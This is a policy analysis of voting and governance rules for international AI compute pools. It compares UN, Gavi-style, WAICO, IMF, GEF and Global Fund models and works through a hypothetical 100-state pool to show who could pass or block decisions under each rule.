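*Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), from the United Nations Secretary-General's office, develops the idea of a fund that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion. The fund would concentrate on countries with almost no AI capacity, most of them very poor, landlocked or small islands. It would aim to give each country a minimum of skills, compute, data and models within two to four years, and would close once it met its goals.

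Even if it spent nothing on electricity, training or data, a $3 billion fund could buy only about 96,000 H100-equivalents at about $31,000 each, the price implied by Scher and colleagues' figures. That is less than 1% of the world's stock, so large contributors would risk little by accepting equal votes in such a fund.

In the main text of the UN report, a steering committee of donors, UN agencies and others, including recipients' representatives, would guide the fund's operational decisions. Smaller donors and civil society would give their views through a separate advisory group. But the report's passage on the Global Fund recommends a board with "balanced representation" of the different interests.

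These arrangements could give recipients very different amounts of power. If the steering committee had five donors, four UN agencies and three recipients, and decided by simple majority, the donors could pass a proposal with the votes of two agencies and no recipients. On a board with ten donors and ten recipients that used the Global Fund's rule of two thirds on each side, the donors would need the votes of seven recipients. The UN report doesn't specify the number of seats or the majority required.

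The committee would not make every important decision. Independent experts would assess investments, and the fund could make payments depend on whether a country met agreed targets. A recipient with a vote could still lose money by missing a target, so its influence would depend partly on who set the targets and judged the results.

The United Nations also suggests a matching service through which companies could supply compute outside the fund. They would offer compute credits (prepaid time on their machines) at cost or below market rates, in return for access to new markets and skilled workers. A country would ask for what it needed, and the service would look for a willing company. No vote would be necessary, but a company could favour countries where it hoped to find customers. Governments and foundations that joined a related coordination platform would also keep control of their own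 spending.

Progress on the fund has been slow. In *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*, Guterres promised in September 2025 to begin consultations soon with governments and potential donors. In July 2026 he was still promising to present recommendations soon, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). By then more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported training network. These centres could start work before governments agreed on a fund, but they would need another source of money for chips.

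### A vaccine alliance for compute

*Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, from the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), proposes an alliance modelled on Gavi that would buy compute and set up regional centres with machines and technical staff. Gavi combines the demand of many poorer countries and buys vaccines for them in bulk, which lowers prices and gives manufacturers a reason to produce more.

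A "Compute Power Fund" would collect money from governments, companies and foundations. It could also sell bonds backed by their pledges of future payments, as Gavi's partners do for vaccines. Recipients would pay a growing share of the cost as their economies grew. Dependent states would therefore gradually become contributors, and the alliance would have to decide whether they should gain votes as they did.

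ITS Rio recommends a board that includes rich and poor governments, technology companies, research institutions and civil society, but does not propose a voting rule. It describes Gavi's board as a model. Of that board's 28 members, 18 represent institutions and groups, nine are independent experts and one is Gavi's chief executive.

Copying Gavi exactly would give recipients less power to block decisions than they have at the Global Fund. When ITS Rio wrote its proposal, Gavi's board had 27 voting members. Developing countries' governments and donor governments each held five of the 18 representative seats. If the board could not reach consensus, two thirds of those voting could decide. If everyone voted, it took ten members to block a proposal, so the five developing-country members needed five allies. At the Global Fund, any four members of the recipients' side can block a proposal.

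Fabro Steibel, the director of ITS Rio, presented the idea at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in June 2025. According to Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025), Steibel described Gavi's work as divided among three groups. One raises and accounts for the money, another decides what to buy, and a third decides how to distribute it. A compute alliance organised this way could give donors more influence over purchases and users more influence over distribution, but Steibel did not say who should sit in each group. The division would be hard to maintain because the choice of what to buy affects who can use it. Chips suited to training large models, for example, would be of little use to a country that only wanted to run existing ones cheaply.

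An alliance may need companies' cooperation, but companies with board seats would be voting on purchases from themselves or their competitors. Gavi has the same conflict because vaccine manufacturers have seats on its board. The UN financing report warns against an "undue preponderance of commercial interests", but a pool would need something more precise, such as a rule that companies cannot vote on contracts they might win.

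Bulk buying also may not work as well for compute. Alisson O'Beirne, a Canadian official on the same panel, argued that countries have more bargaining power when they act together. But OpenAI's Ivy Lau-Schindewolf pointed out that everyone needs more compute, including rich countries. A company that makes a vaccine against a disease of poor countries may have few other customers for it, whereas a chip seller can usually find a richer buyer. O'Beirne also announced that Canada and Britain would put $10 million into an "equal compute network". That would pay for about 320 H100-equivalents.

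### Pools in which every member pays

Forethought lists the size and diversity of the membership among the basic design choices for international organisations. The UN and ITS Rio have in mind both rich and poor states as members, most of which would pay little. The Oxford blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues is for middle-sized economies that would share the cost of training advanced models.

If ten of them each paid $2 billion towards a $20 billion cluster, equal votes and votes by contribution would produce the same result. But if one member paid $6.5 billion and the other nine paid $1.5 billion each, the largest contributor would have 32.5% of the votes by contribution and 10% under equal voting. Even then, no member could outvote the rest alone, and every member would have some money at stake. Contributors would find equal votes easier to accept here than in a pool where most members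 paid nothing.

Such a group avoids the dispute over votes partly by leaving out the states that could not afford to join. Members might still sell or give them access, but outsiders would have no vote on the terms.

Forethought's work on Intelsat proposes a US-led project to develop advanced AI with other countries, in which members would vote in proportion to their share of the ownership. This resembles Intelsat's early years, when the American share of the votes matched its share of the investment. An American majority would make the United States more willing to take part, and partners would get some influence over a project that the United States might otherwise run alone.

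Votes allocated by equity would give a state with little money almost no influence. Suppose the project sold $100 billion of equity and a small African country bought $10 million of it. The country would have 0.01% of the votes. If the project then sold another $100 billion of equity to pay for new chips and the country bought none, its share would fall to 0.005%. Any free compute the country received would depend on a promise from the owners, which a simple majority could break unless the founding agreement required a larger majority.

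Equity would suit a venture that expects profits, because owners usually share profits as well as votes. It fits less well when the purpose is to supply compute to people who cannot pay for it, because the owners would give up income each time they voted to allocate more free chip-hours.

### WAICO gives each member an equal vote

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The founders included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya.

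Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam followed on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. By 9 November, China counted 38 founding members and had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Cao and Sun (2026) in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, an article from China's state news agency. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so it then needed two more.

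Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed the agreement article by article. The agreement creates only two main bodies, a Council of all member states and a Secretariat. The Council makes the decisions and can set up subsidiary bodies. It elects a chairperson at its annual meeting, taking into account a fair balance between regions. Any state can apply for membership, but the Council must approve each application.

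Article 7 contains the voting rule:

1. At least two thirds of the members must attend for the Council to make decisions.
2. The members present must first try to reach consensus.
3. If they have exhausted every effort and still disagree, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

Each member has one vote, regardless of its population, contribution or computing capacity. The table shows how many votes a decision would need after three ratifications, with the 29 original signatories, and with all 38 founding members.

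| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes to pass if only a quorum attends | Votes to pass if everyone attends | Votes to block if everyone attends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

The figures assume that everyone who attends votes yes or no. With 29 members, a proposal needs at least 14 votes, not the 13 Magliveras gives, because two thirds of 20 is 13.3. Magliveras also warns that with only three members, two could meet and one could carry a decision, but one vote out of two is only half, so both would have to agree unless one abstained.

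Abstentions could greatly reduce the number of votes needed to pass a decision. In UN practice, a member that abstains does not count as "voting". If WAICO follows that practice, and 26 of its 38 members attend and 11 of those abstain, ten of the remaining 15 votes would be enough. By contrast, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against at the Global Fund, and at the IMF for decisions that require its larger majorities. Not counting abstentions makes it easier to reach decisions when many governments have no strong opinion, but it could also let a small group decide for everyone.

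Absence can also block a decision. With 38 members, 13 could prevent a quorum by staying away, the same number that could defeat a proposal by voting no. Small states might miss meetings because they have few diplomats, and their absence could hold up business that nobody opposes.

China's formal power in the Council is therefore small. If all 38 members voted, China would need 25 others to pass a proposal and 12 others to block one. Its informal influence is probably much greater. Magliveras describes WAICO as a project that one state devised and has so far carried out. China also hosts the headquarters, and many members might hesitate to vote against a large trading partner and lender.

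China did not accept equal votes at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it supplied the most capital and took enough votes to block major decisions alone. It may have accepted them at WAICO because WAICO mainly coordinates policies and helps members build skills, so being outvoted there would harm China much less than losing control of its capital at the bank. China may also have needed equal votes to attract members and to support its argument that AI governance should include developing countries. Both explanations could be true, but the first suggests that WAICO is weak evidence that China would accept equal votes over a large stock of chips.

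### Dues by postal class

WAICO members' dues will follow a scale based on their contribution classes at the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that coordinates international mail. According to Magliveras, the UPU has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. WAICO's Council can also consider a member's economic development and ability to pay. The Council has to adopt financial rules that will set out the details.

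Under a class system, each class pays a set number of units. The organisation divides its budget by the total number of units to find the price of one, then multiplies that price by each member's units. Suppose that of 29 members, one paid 50 units, eight paid 10 each and 20 paid half a unit each. That would make 140 units. With a budget of $14 million, a unit would cost $100,000, and the bills would be as follows:

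| Group of members | Dues per member | Share of the budget paid by the group | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large payer | $5 million | 36% | 3% |
| Eight middle payers | $1 million | 57% | 28% |
| Twenty small payers | $50,000 | 7% | 69% |

The 20 small payers in this example could pass any decision that needed two thirds of the votes, including a budget increase, even though they paid only 7% of the budget. Large payers at many UN agencies accept a similar imbalance, partly because the sums are modest. They can also threaten to leave. A member can withdraw from WAICO with at least a year's notice, but it must still pay any dues it owes.

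Magliveras finds the choice of the postal scale puzzling. The scale is practical because states already have a postal class, so WAICO's members can start from that instead of negotiating a new scale. But it has no connection to AI, so a member that doubled its number of data centres would keep the same postal class and the same vote.

The agreement also allows contributions from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. The Council must approve each contribution, and no contribution may restrict or distort WAICO's purposes. How much this rule protects WAICO's members will depend on what they count as a distortion. For example, a company that offered compute only to countries using its software would probably claim to be helping to spread AI.

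WAICO may also earn money from joint projects, which Magliveras takes to mean that it could sell services to members and others. Enough of this income would make WAICO less dependent on its biggest payers, but it might also favour members that could afford the services.

### What WAICO can do about compute

According to Magliveras, WAICO is to build a platform that matches supply with demand among its members, help them develop skills, coordinate their AI strategies and technical standards, and encourage open-source software. It is also to support work on AI at the UN and cooperate with other organisations. Magliveras does not list allocating compute among its functions. The agreement limits WAICO to civilian uses of AI.

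The matching platform comes closest to a compute pool. Members could offer their spare chips there or ask to use another member's. But each owner would decide whether to share its chips and on what terms, so the Council would have no chip-hours to allocate by vote.

China has been more specific about training. President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Countries need skilled people to use compute well, but training does not replace access to the chips.

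WAICO's Council might later accept donated chips and create a subsidiary body to run them, if members interpret broadly enough its purpose of making AI more accessible. Most of the chips would probably have to come from China. The United States, which has most of the world's compute, is not a founding member, and Magliveras expects the European Union to stay out because it already has a binding AI law.

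### Regional pools and the Bridgetown summit

In November 2026, governments and others at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. It urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would set up the pools together, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

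The proposal adds a new kind of institution to the debate, but Xinhua's article gives no figures for the size of the pools and no details of who would own the chips or vote on their use. A treaty would have to settle these questions.

Equal votes might be easier to agree on within a region than in a global pool. In the eastern Caribbean, for example, members would be small states with similar needs, and none would supply most of the chips. Agreement would be harder in southern Africa, because South Africa's economy is far larger than its neighbours'. In either region, much of the money would probably come from foreign governments, companies and foundations. Members with equal votes could still disagree with these donors about whether the donors should vote too.

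Regional pools could also repeat existing funding gaps. The UN financing report notes that even if a proposed $60 billion fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might not benefit from the AI funding announced so far. A region with few rich members or interested donors might have a fair voting rule but very few chips. A global fund could move resources between regions, but the regions would then have to agree on a voting rule or a formula for dividing the resources.

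### What governments have said about who should decide

The American government has mostly said what it opposes. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected international bodies' attempts to centralize control of AI. The government has instead promoted exports of American chips, models and software, which lets it and American companies choose their partners and negotiate terms with each.

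The United States also opposed the UN's scientific panel on AI, 40 experts who assess the technology's risks and benefits. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate and that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

The vote shows how little weight the country with the most compute has under one state, one vote. This made little practical difference to the panel, which can publish its findings without American approval. A majority would not be enough for a compute pool, because 117 states could vote on how to use American chips but could not make the United States supply them.

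American policy may change again. In March 2024, under a different president, the United States sponsored a General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which passed without a vote. But the resolution created no body with authority over American companies or chips, so it does not show that that administration would have accepted equal votes in a compute pool.

China presents itself as the developing countries' partner. Xi called WAICO a response to the call of the Global South (developing countries), according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China's foreign ministry describes the organisation's guiding idea as "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". The Chinese government has backed this idea with equal votes in WAICO but has not offered other countries a vote over its own data centres.

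China's preferred forum is also less clear than its support for equal participation. It backs AI work at the UN but founded WAICO outside the UN system. Magliveras cites the suggestion that China will use WAICO to influence UN discussions. WAICO's members could agree on a position by a two-thirds vote and then promote it at the UN, where 38 states would have about a fifth of General Assembly votes.

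Developing countries have good reason to want more say in these decisions. The UN High-level Advisory Body examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, had joined none of them, while seven rich countries had joined all of them.

However, their governments do not all want the same thing. At WAICO's launch, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, welcomed Chinese leadership and hoped the organisation would become a leading institution for AI. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said in Bridgetown that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Mottley's aim would require reliable access to compute as well as a vote, so a country that depended on a single supplier might struggle to achieve it even with an equal vote.

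Guterres has repeatedly said that every nation needs a seat at the table. That demand is compatible with almost any voting rule that governments have tried. Tuvalu, for example, has its own full vote in the UN General Assembly but only a shared seat on the IMF's board.

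## The rules applied to one hypothetical compute pool

Suppose 100 states set up a pool of 100,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $3.1 billion at the price used earlier. State A supplies 45% of the chips and state B 30%. Eight middle states supply 2.5% each, and 90 dependent states supply the remaining 5%, about 56 chips each. These numbers are invented, but the pool's size is plausible. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has fifteen times as much capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

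The table shows who could pass or block a decision in this pool under each rule. It assumes that everyone votes yes or no, except in the row on WAICO's quorum.

| Rule | Who can pass a decision | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, two thirds needed | Any 67 states | Any 34 states |
| The same, if only WAICO's quorum of 67 attends | Any 45 of the 67 | Any 23 of the 67 |
| IMF-style votes, simple majority | A and B; or A and four middle states | A and four middle states; or A and B |
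| IMF-style votes, 85% needed | A, B and six middle states | A; B; or seven middle states |
| GEF-style double majority | 60 states, including A, that have supplied 60% | A; or any 41 states |
| The same, counting no state above 30 points | 60 states with 60% of the counted points | A and B; either of them with two middle states; or any 41 states |
| Global Fund-style, one seat for each contributor | Seven contributors and seven dependent states' seats | Any four seats on the same side |
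| The same, but A has four of the ten contributor seats | Seven seats on each side, including some of A's | A; or any four seats on the same side |

### Equal votes

With one vote per state, the 90 dependent states can pass any decision on their own, even if 23 of them vote no. A and B have only two votes between them. The ten contributors supply 95% of the chips but need 24 dependent states to join them to block a decision.

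A proposal needs fewer votes to pass when attendance is low. With 67 states present under WAICO's quorum rule, 45 dependent states could decide for everyone, although together they supply only 2.5% of the chips, as much as one middle state. If abstentions did not count and 22 of the 67 states abstained, 30 votes would be enough. The contributors could not prevent this by staying away, because the dependent states can form a quorum without them.

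Equal votes do not protect dependent states from each other either. Any 67 members could divide the whole pool among themselves, about 1,490 chips each, and leave the other 33 with nothing. The losers could then offer some of the winners a better deal, so the next vote might produce a different division.

### Votes by contribution

Under an IMF-style rule, members share 5.5% of the votes equally and receive the rest in proportion to their chips. The dependent states, with 5% of the chips, get 9.7% of the votes, and the eight middle states get 19.3%.

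| | A | B | Each middle state | Each dependent state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chips | 45% | 30% | 2.5% | 0.06% |
| Share of votes | 42.6% | 28.4% | 2.4% | 0.11% |
| Banzhaf power under a simple majority | 77% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

A and B together have 71% of the votes. They can pass ordinary business without any other state, and because the IMF requires 70% to suspend a member's voting rights, under the same rule they could suspend those of any other member.

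B has much less power than its 28.4% of the votes suggests. It has almost twelve times as many votes as a middle state but hardly more power on the Banzhaf index, which measures how often a member's vote changes the result. If the smaller states split evenly, A's side has 57% of the votes and wins without B. B's vote matters only when at least seven of the eight middle states oppose A. B would have more influence than the index suggests if the middle states usually sided with it, but its negotiators should not assume that contributing 30% of the chips will give them 30% of the influence.

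When a decision needs 85% of the votes, A and B can each block it alone. The dependent states cannot, even if all 90 vote together. A, B and six middle states together hold 85.5%, so they could change the distribution of votes without the consent of any dependent state. But if the pool also copies the IMF's requirement that three fifths of the members approve an amendment, any 41 states could block one.

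Raising the equal votes to 12% of the total, as at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, would give the dependent states 15.2% of the vote, just enough to block decisions that need an 85% majority. They would lose that veto if two of them did not vote with the rest. With equal votes at the IMF's original 11.3%, they would fall slightly short of a veto.

### Two counts, with and without a cap

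Under a GEF-style double majority, a decision needs the support of 60 of the 100 states, and its supporters must have supplied 60% of the compute. A can block any decision alone, because the other 99 states have supplied only 55%. B cannot block one alone, because the others have supplied 70%. B could block a decision with five middle states, or with four middle states and one dependent state.

Any 41 states can also block a decision, even 41 dependent states that together have supplied just over 2% of the chips. The ten contributors therefore need at least 50 dependent states to vote with them. A has supplied more than 40% of the chips, so it can block a decision alone, which no GEF donor can do.

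The pool could weaken A's veto by capping how much of a state's contribution counts. If the cap is 30 points, A and B have 30 each, the middle states have 20 between them and the dependent states have 5, for a total of 85. A decision then needs 51 points. The other states have 55, so A needs an ally to block them. A and B can block a decision together, and either can do so with two middle states.

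This works only if the treaty recalculates the total after applying the cap. If a decision still needed 60 of the original 100 points, A would keep its veto, because the other members would have only 55 points between them. B would gain a veto too, since the members other than B would also have 55.

Intelsat divided votes above its cap equally among the other members. The same rule would share out A's extra 15 points and raise the dependent states' combined total from 5 points to almost 19. A would then need four middle states instead of two to block a decision without B or any dependent state. A would probably resist this more strongly than a simple cap, because votes based on its own chips would go to states that might oppose it.

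Requiring a minimum number of opponents would also stop a large member from blocking a proposal alone. In the Council of the EU, a proposal that fails the population test can still pass unless at least four members oppose it, as Forethought notes. In this pool, A could meet that requirement by recruiting three dependent states, perhaps by offering them chips from outside the pool. Two middle states would probably be harder to win over, so the cap restrains A more than this requirement does.

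But a cap gives A less reason to contribute. A could withdraw a third of its chips without losing any counted points, and the pool would shrink from 100,000 chips to 85,000. A might instead give those 15,000 chips to a friendly middle state, which could contribute them under its own name. That state would then have 17.5 points, and the two could block decisions together. To prevent this, the treaty would need a rule that counts chips towards the state that paid for them.

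### Seats for contributors and dependent states

On a board like the Global Fund's, a decision needs two thirds of the votes on each side. Suppose the compute pool gives one seat each to A, B and the eight middle states, and ten seats to the dependent states, with nine states sharing each seat.

Seven of the eight middle states, supplying 17.5% of the chips, could then outvote A and B on the contributors' side. A and B would need the votes of two middle states to block a decision. The Global Fund, on which this pool is modeled, requires at least 6% of contributions for a donor seat. None of the eight middle states would reach that minimum, so this pool would give seats to smaller contributors than the Global Fund does.

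The shared seats also reduce the number of dependent states needed to pass or block a measure. If each group of nine follows its majority, five states control a seat. Thirty-five dependent states can then control seven seats, and 20 can control four, which is enough to block a decision. Seven middle states and 35 dependent states could therefore pass a measure opposed by the other 58 members, which supply four fifths of the chips.

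A would probably ask for more seats. With four of the ten contributor seats, it could block any decision alone, as it can under the uncapped GEF rule. If A and B had three each and the middle states shared four, A and B could block a decision together, or either could with the help of one middle seat, but neither could do so alone. This is close to the result under the 30-point cap, and nobody would have to recalculate votes after each delivery of chips.

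### If A leaves

If A leaves, the pool keeps 55,000 chips. If an allocation formula gives the dependent states 40% of the pool, their total would fall from 40,000 chips to 22,000, or from about 444 chips per state to about 244.

A could use this threat to win concessions it lacks the votes for. If it demanded that the dependent states' share be cut from 40% to 25%, they would keep 25,000 chips by agreeing and 22,000 by refusing, so they would have reason to agree even under equal votes, where A has one vote in a hundred. The threat works only if A is willing to carry it out. A might be unwilling if it valued the goodwill it gained through the pool, or if a global cap on AI development left it with few legal uses for the chips it took back.

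If A left, B would supply 54.5% of the remaining chips and would also gain power under some rules. Under the IMF-style rule, it would have 51.6% of the votes, enough to pass ordinary business alone. Under the GEF-style rule, it would gain the veto that A had. The 30-point cap would not prevent this, because B never supplied more than 30 points.

A cap set at 30% of whatever the pool currently holds would do slightly better. B would count for 16.5 points out of 41.5, and the other members could narrowly overrule it, with 25 points against the 24.9 needed. But any two dependent states could change the result back in B's favour. B would not gain in this way under equal votes or the Global Fund's rule, because one contributor's departure would not increase the number of votes B held.

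A notice period, such as WAICO's minimum of one year, could give the other members time to adjust. A state leaves the GEF by depositing a notice with the secretariat, according to GEF. The World Bank, as trustee, holds the money that donors have already paid. A compute pool would have no such reserve if A's contribution were chips in A's own data centres.

A year might be long enough to rent 45,000 replacement chips, but not to build a very large data centre. A site that uses a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. The treaty could require large contributors to deposit enough money to rent replacements during the notice period, and let the pool keep the money if a contributor cut off its chips early. A could still leave, but it would have to pay for the disruption if it left suddenly.

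### The host's off switch

A donor that has paid money to a trustee needs the trustee's cooperation to get it back, but a state that hosts chips keeps physical control of them. If the pool voted to give chip-hours to a government that A disliked, A could order its data centres to refuse the work. The vote would be valid, but the pool could enforce it only by penalising A, which might then leave.

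If A paid for chips in B's territory instead of its own, B could disconnect them. Splitting the pool's machines equally among ten countries would limit the damage a single host could do. But the pool would need more buildings and staff, and training one large model across distant sites would be harder.

Security hardware might eventually let members share control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chip does. The second processor could enforce rules that the owner sets, or rules that a quorum of states must approve. Changing how the chips operate could then require a vote under the pool's voting rule. If a government broke open the enclosure, a mechanism would erase the chip's secret keys and might also disable the chip permanently.

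This would stop A from secretly using the pool's chips for something else, but not from cutting off their electricity. It could also create a new kind of veto. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processors could require a software update about every three months and stop the chip if none arrived. If members had to approve each update by vote, a blocking minority could shut down the pool by voting against one. Under the GEF-style rule, A could do this alone. The pool could avoid this by letting routine security updates go through automatically and voting only on changes to the rules.

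The technology is also not yet usable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A pool founded in 2027 would have to start with ordinary chips and trust its hosts.

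### Export law

A's own laws may also stop it from carrying out the pool's decisions. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and proposed rules would extend limits to cloud services that offer the same computing power remotely, as Ansari notes. A member could therefore win a vote for chip-hours that the host cannot legally provide.

Suppose A's law bars ten dependent states from using its chips. Their share under the formula is about 4,400 chips, which B could supply from its 30,000. A's machines would then have to cover B's own allocation or that of other states. But if companies in A also designed B's chips, A might have attached conditions to their sale that ruled out the ten states there too. A would then have a veto over who could use most of the pool, whatever the treaty's voting rules were.

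Money causes fewer problems of this kind, because a fund can often pay a recipient from another donor's contribution. The founders of a compute pool could require A to grant a general licence for all members before its chips earned any votes, but A would probably refuse to include a military rival. A less demanding rule would give restricted chips fewer votes, so that a chip available to only 80 of the 100 members earned 80% of an unrestricted chip's votes.

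### Ageing chips and cheaper AI

AI chips lose value because newer ones do more for the same price. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. At that rate, a state that spends $1 billion two years from now will get about 2.2 times as much computing power as a state that spends it today.

If votes depend on computing power, members have a reason to wait. A government that delayed its purchase by a year would get 49% more votes for the same money, but the pool would go without its chips that year. If votes depend on money, members lose no votes by paying early, but they keep those votes after their chips become outdated. The pool could instead credit members for the chip-hours they supply each year, so a state that waited would earn no credit for the year it missed.

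The cost of using AI has fallen faster than the cost of chips. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calculates that the price of reaching a given score on AI tests has fallen 13-fold a year, about six times as fast as the price of compute. Better models and competition between companies probably explain much of the difference. The rate varies with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly declines of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

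These falling costs help a dependent state that wants a fixed service. Suppose its hospitals need 1,000 chips today to run a model that translates for patients. If the pool's costs fell as fast as market prices, 77 chips would be enough a year later. The savings would probably shrink after that, because Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest soon after AI first reaches a given level of performance, and that the decline slows to about fivefold a year two years later.

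A state that wants to train leading models would instead need more chips each year. The compute used to train such models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the share of a leading training run that a fixed allocation of 444 chips could cover would fall each year to a fifth of what it was the year before. A treaty that promised each member a fixed number of chips would soon satisfy the hospitals but leave states that want to train leading models further behind. A percentage of the pool would serve those states better if contributors kept adding chips.

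### Pledged, delivered or cumulative compute

Who has a veto can depend on whether the pool counts promised or delivered contributions. Suppose A has delivered only 15,000 of the 45,000 chips it promised, and everyone else has delivered in full. If the GEF-style rule counts promises, A can block decisions alone. If it counts deliveries, A has 21% of the total and loses its veto, while B has 43% and gains one.

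Promised chips may never arrive, just as the Global Fund could not rely on all the money it expected in 2025. But giving no weight to promises might discourage A from starting a project that takes two years to build. The pool could give A a temporary seat without a vote, or a small number of votes that expire if the chips are late.

To see how much past contributions can matter, suppose all members spend the same amount each year for ten years, in the proportions of the original pool, and performance per dollar rises by 49% a year. In the eleventh year, A supplies nothing but does not withdraw its promise, and the others continue to contribute.

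| What the pool counts | A's share | B's share | Who can block alone under the GEF-style rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised compute | 45% | 30% | A |
| All money spent since the start | 43% | 31% | A |
| All computing power bought since the start | 35% | 35% | Neither |
| The last three periods, weighted 50%, 30% and 20% | 23% | 42% | B |
| This year's deliveries | 0% | 55% | B |

Counting all the money spent, as the GEF does, would let A keep its veto for two years after it stopped contributing. Counting all the computing power would end the veto in the first year, because recent purchases were larger. The weights in the fourth row come from the Global Fund's rule for donor seats. With these weights, a state could miss a year without losing all its influence, but B's position would depend heavily on what A does. If a pool counted only current deliveries, votes could swing whenever a data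 centre closed for repairs.

Whichever total the members chose, somebody would have to measure deliveries. Cloud companies already record the chip-hours and types of chip each customer uses for billing. Ansari rates these records as ready to use for monitoring, but they cover only one company at a time and leave out machines that organisations run for themselves. A's data centre operator would also supply the figures that determined A's votes.

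The pool could compare the operator's bills with records kept by the users, since every delivered chip-hour should appear in both. Electricity meters would offer a rough check, but they cannot distinguish AI work from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own operations. Ansari considers these counters weak protection against cheating, because their designers intended them for finding faults and operators can access them through the chip's built-in software.

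Members would also have to decide whether idle chips count toward votes. If only used hours earned votes, dependent states could reduce A's votes by avoiding its machines. If all available hours counted, A could offer chips that were switched on but slow to reach or hard to use. The pool could count available hours, send test jobs at random times, and impose a penalty when a machine failed to complete one.

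The unit of measurement could also shift votes. H100-equivalents compare how fast chips do arithmetic, but running a model also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Suppose A's newer chips have 1.5 times as much capacity for running models as other members' chips with the same arithmetic speed. Measured by that capacity, A's share of the pool would rise from 45% to 55%, and B's would fall from 30% to 24%. Dependent states that mainly want to run models might prefer this measure for allocating compute, but using it for voting as well would give A more votes.

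### Voting on a formula instead of each share

If the members voted every three months on each dependent state's share, they would hold 360 votes a year. Under any rule that let A block decisions, A could ask for a favour at each vote. A failed vote would also waste compute unless the treaty provided a default allocation. If the whole pool stood idle for 90 days, members would lose 216 million chip-hours.

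Members might vote on a formula once every four years, and staff would use it to calculate the shares in between. This would make it harder for A to punish a particular dependent state, because A would have to propose a new criterion, which would probably affect other states too and lead some of them to oppose it. Earlier studies of the World Bank and IMF also suggest that favouritism is more common where boards decide case by case.

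Dependent states would still disagree about the formula. A state with 50 million people would get 50 times as many chips as a state with 1 million if chips were allocated by population, about seven times as many if they were allocated by the square root of population, and the same number under equal shares. Because a few very large countries can pull up the average population, most dependent states might be below it and so get more chips from equal shares than from allocation by population. If there were at least 67 such states, they could impose equal shares on the others under one state, one vote. Under the GEF-style rule, they would also need A's consent.

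The default when members cannot agree on a new formula matters as much as the majority needed to adopt one. If the old formula stays in force, A can use its veto only to protect its current share. If that share is 10% of the compute and A wants 20%, it would have to persuade at least 59 other states to approve the change. If the old formula expires instead, A can refuse to renew it until the others agree to 20%, and the chips go unused in the meantime.

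Any 41 of the dependent states could use an expiring formula to demand a larger share from the contributors. Keeping the old formula would remove that threat but make the formula hard to correct if the members' needs changed. A new state with no data from earlier years might receive nothing until the others agreed to include it. The treaty could let staff update population and income figures automatically, while members voted only on which figures to use and how much weight to give each.

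The formula should also allocate percentages of the available chips rather than fixed amounts. If the pool had promised the dependent states 40,000 chips and A left, only 15,000 of the remaining 55,000 would be available to B and the middle states, which supply 50,000. B would then have a strong reason to leave too, which would leave the pool with 25,000 chips, fewer than it had promised the dependent states.
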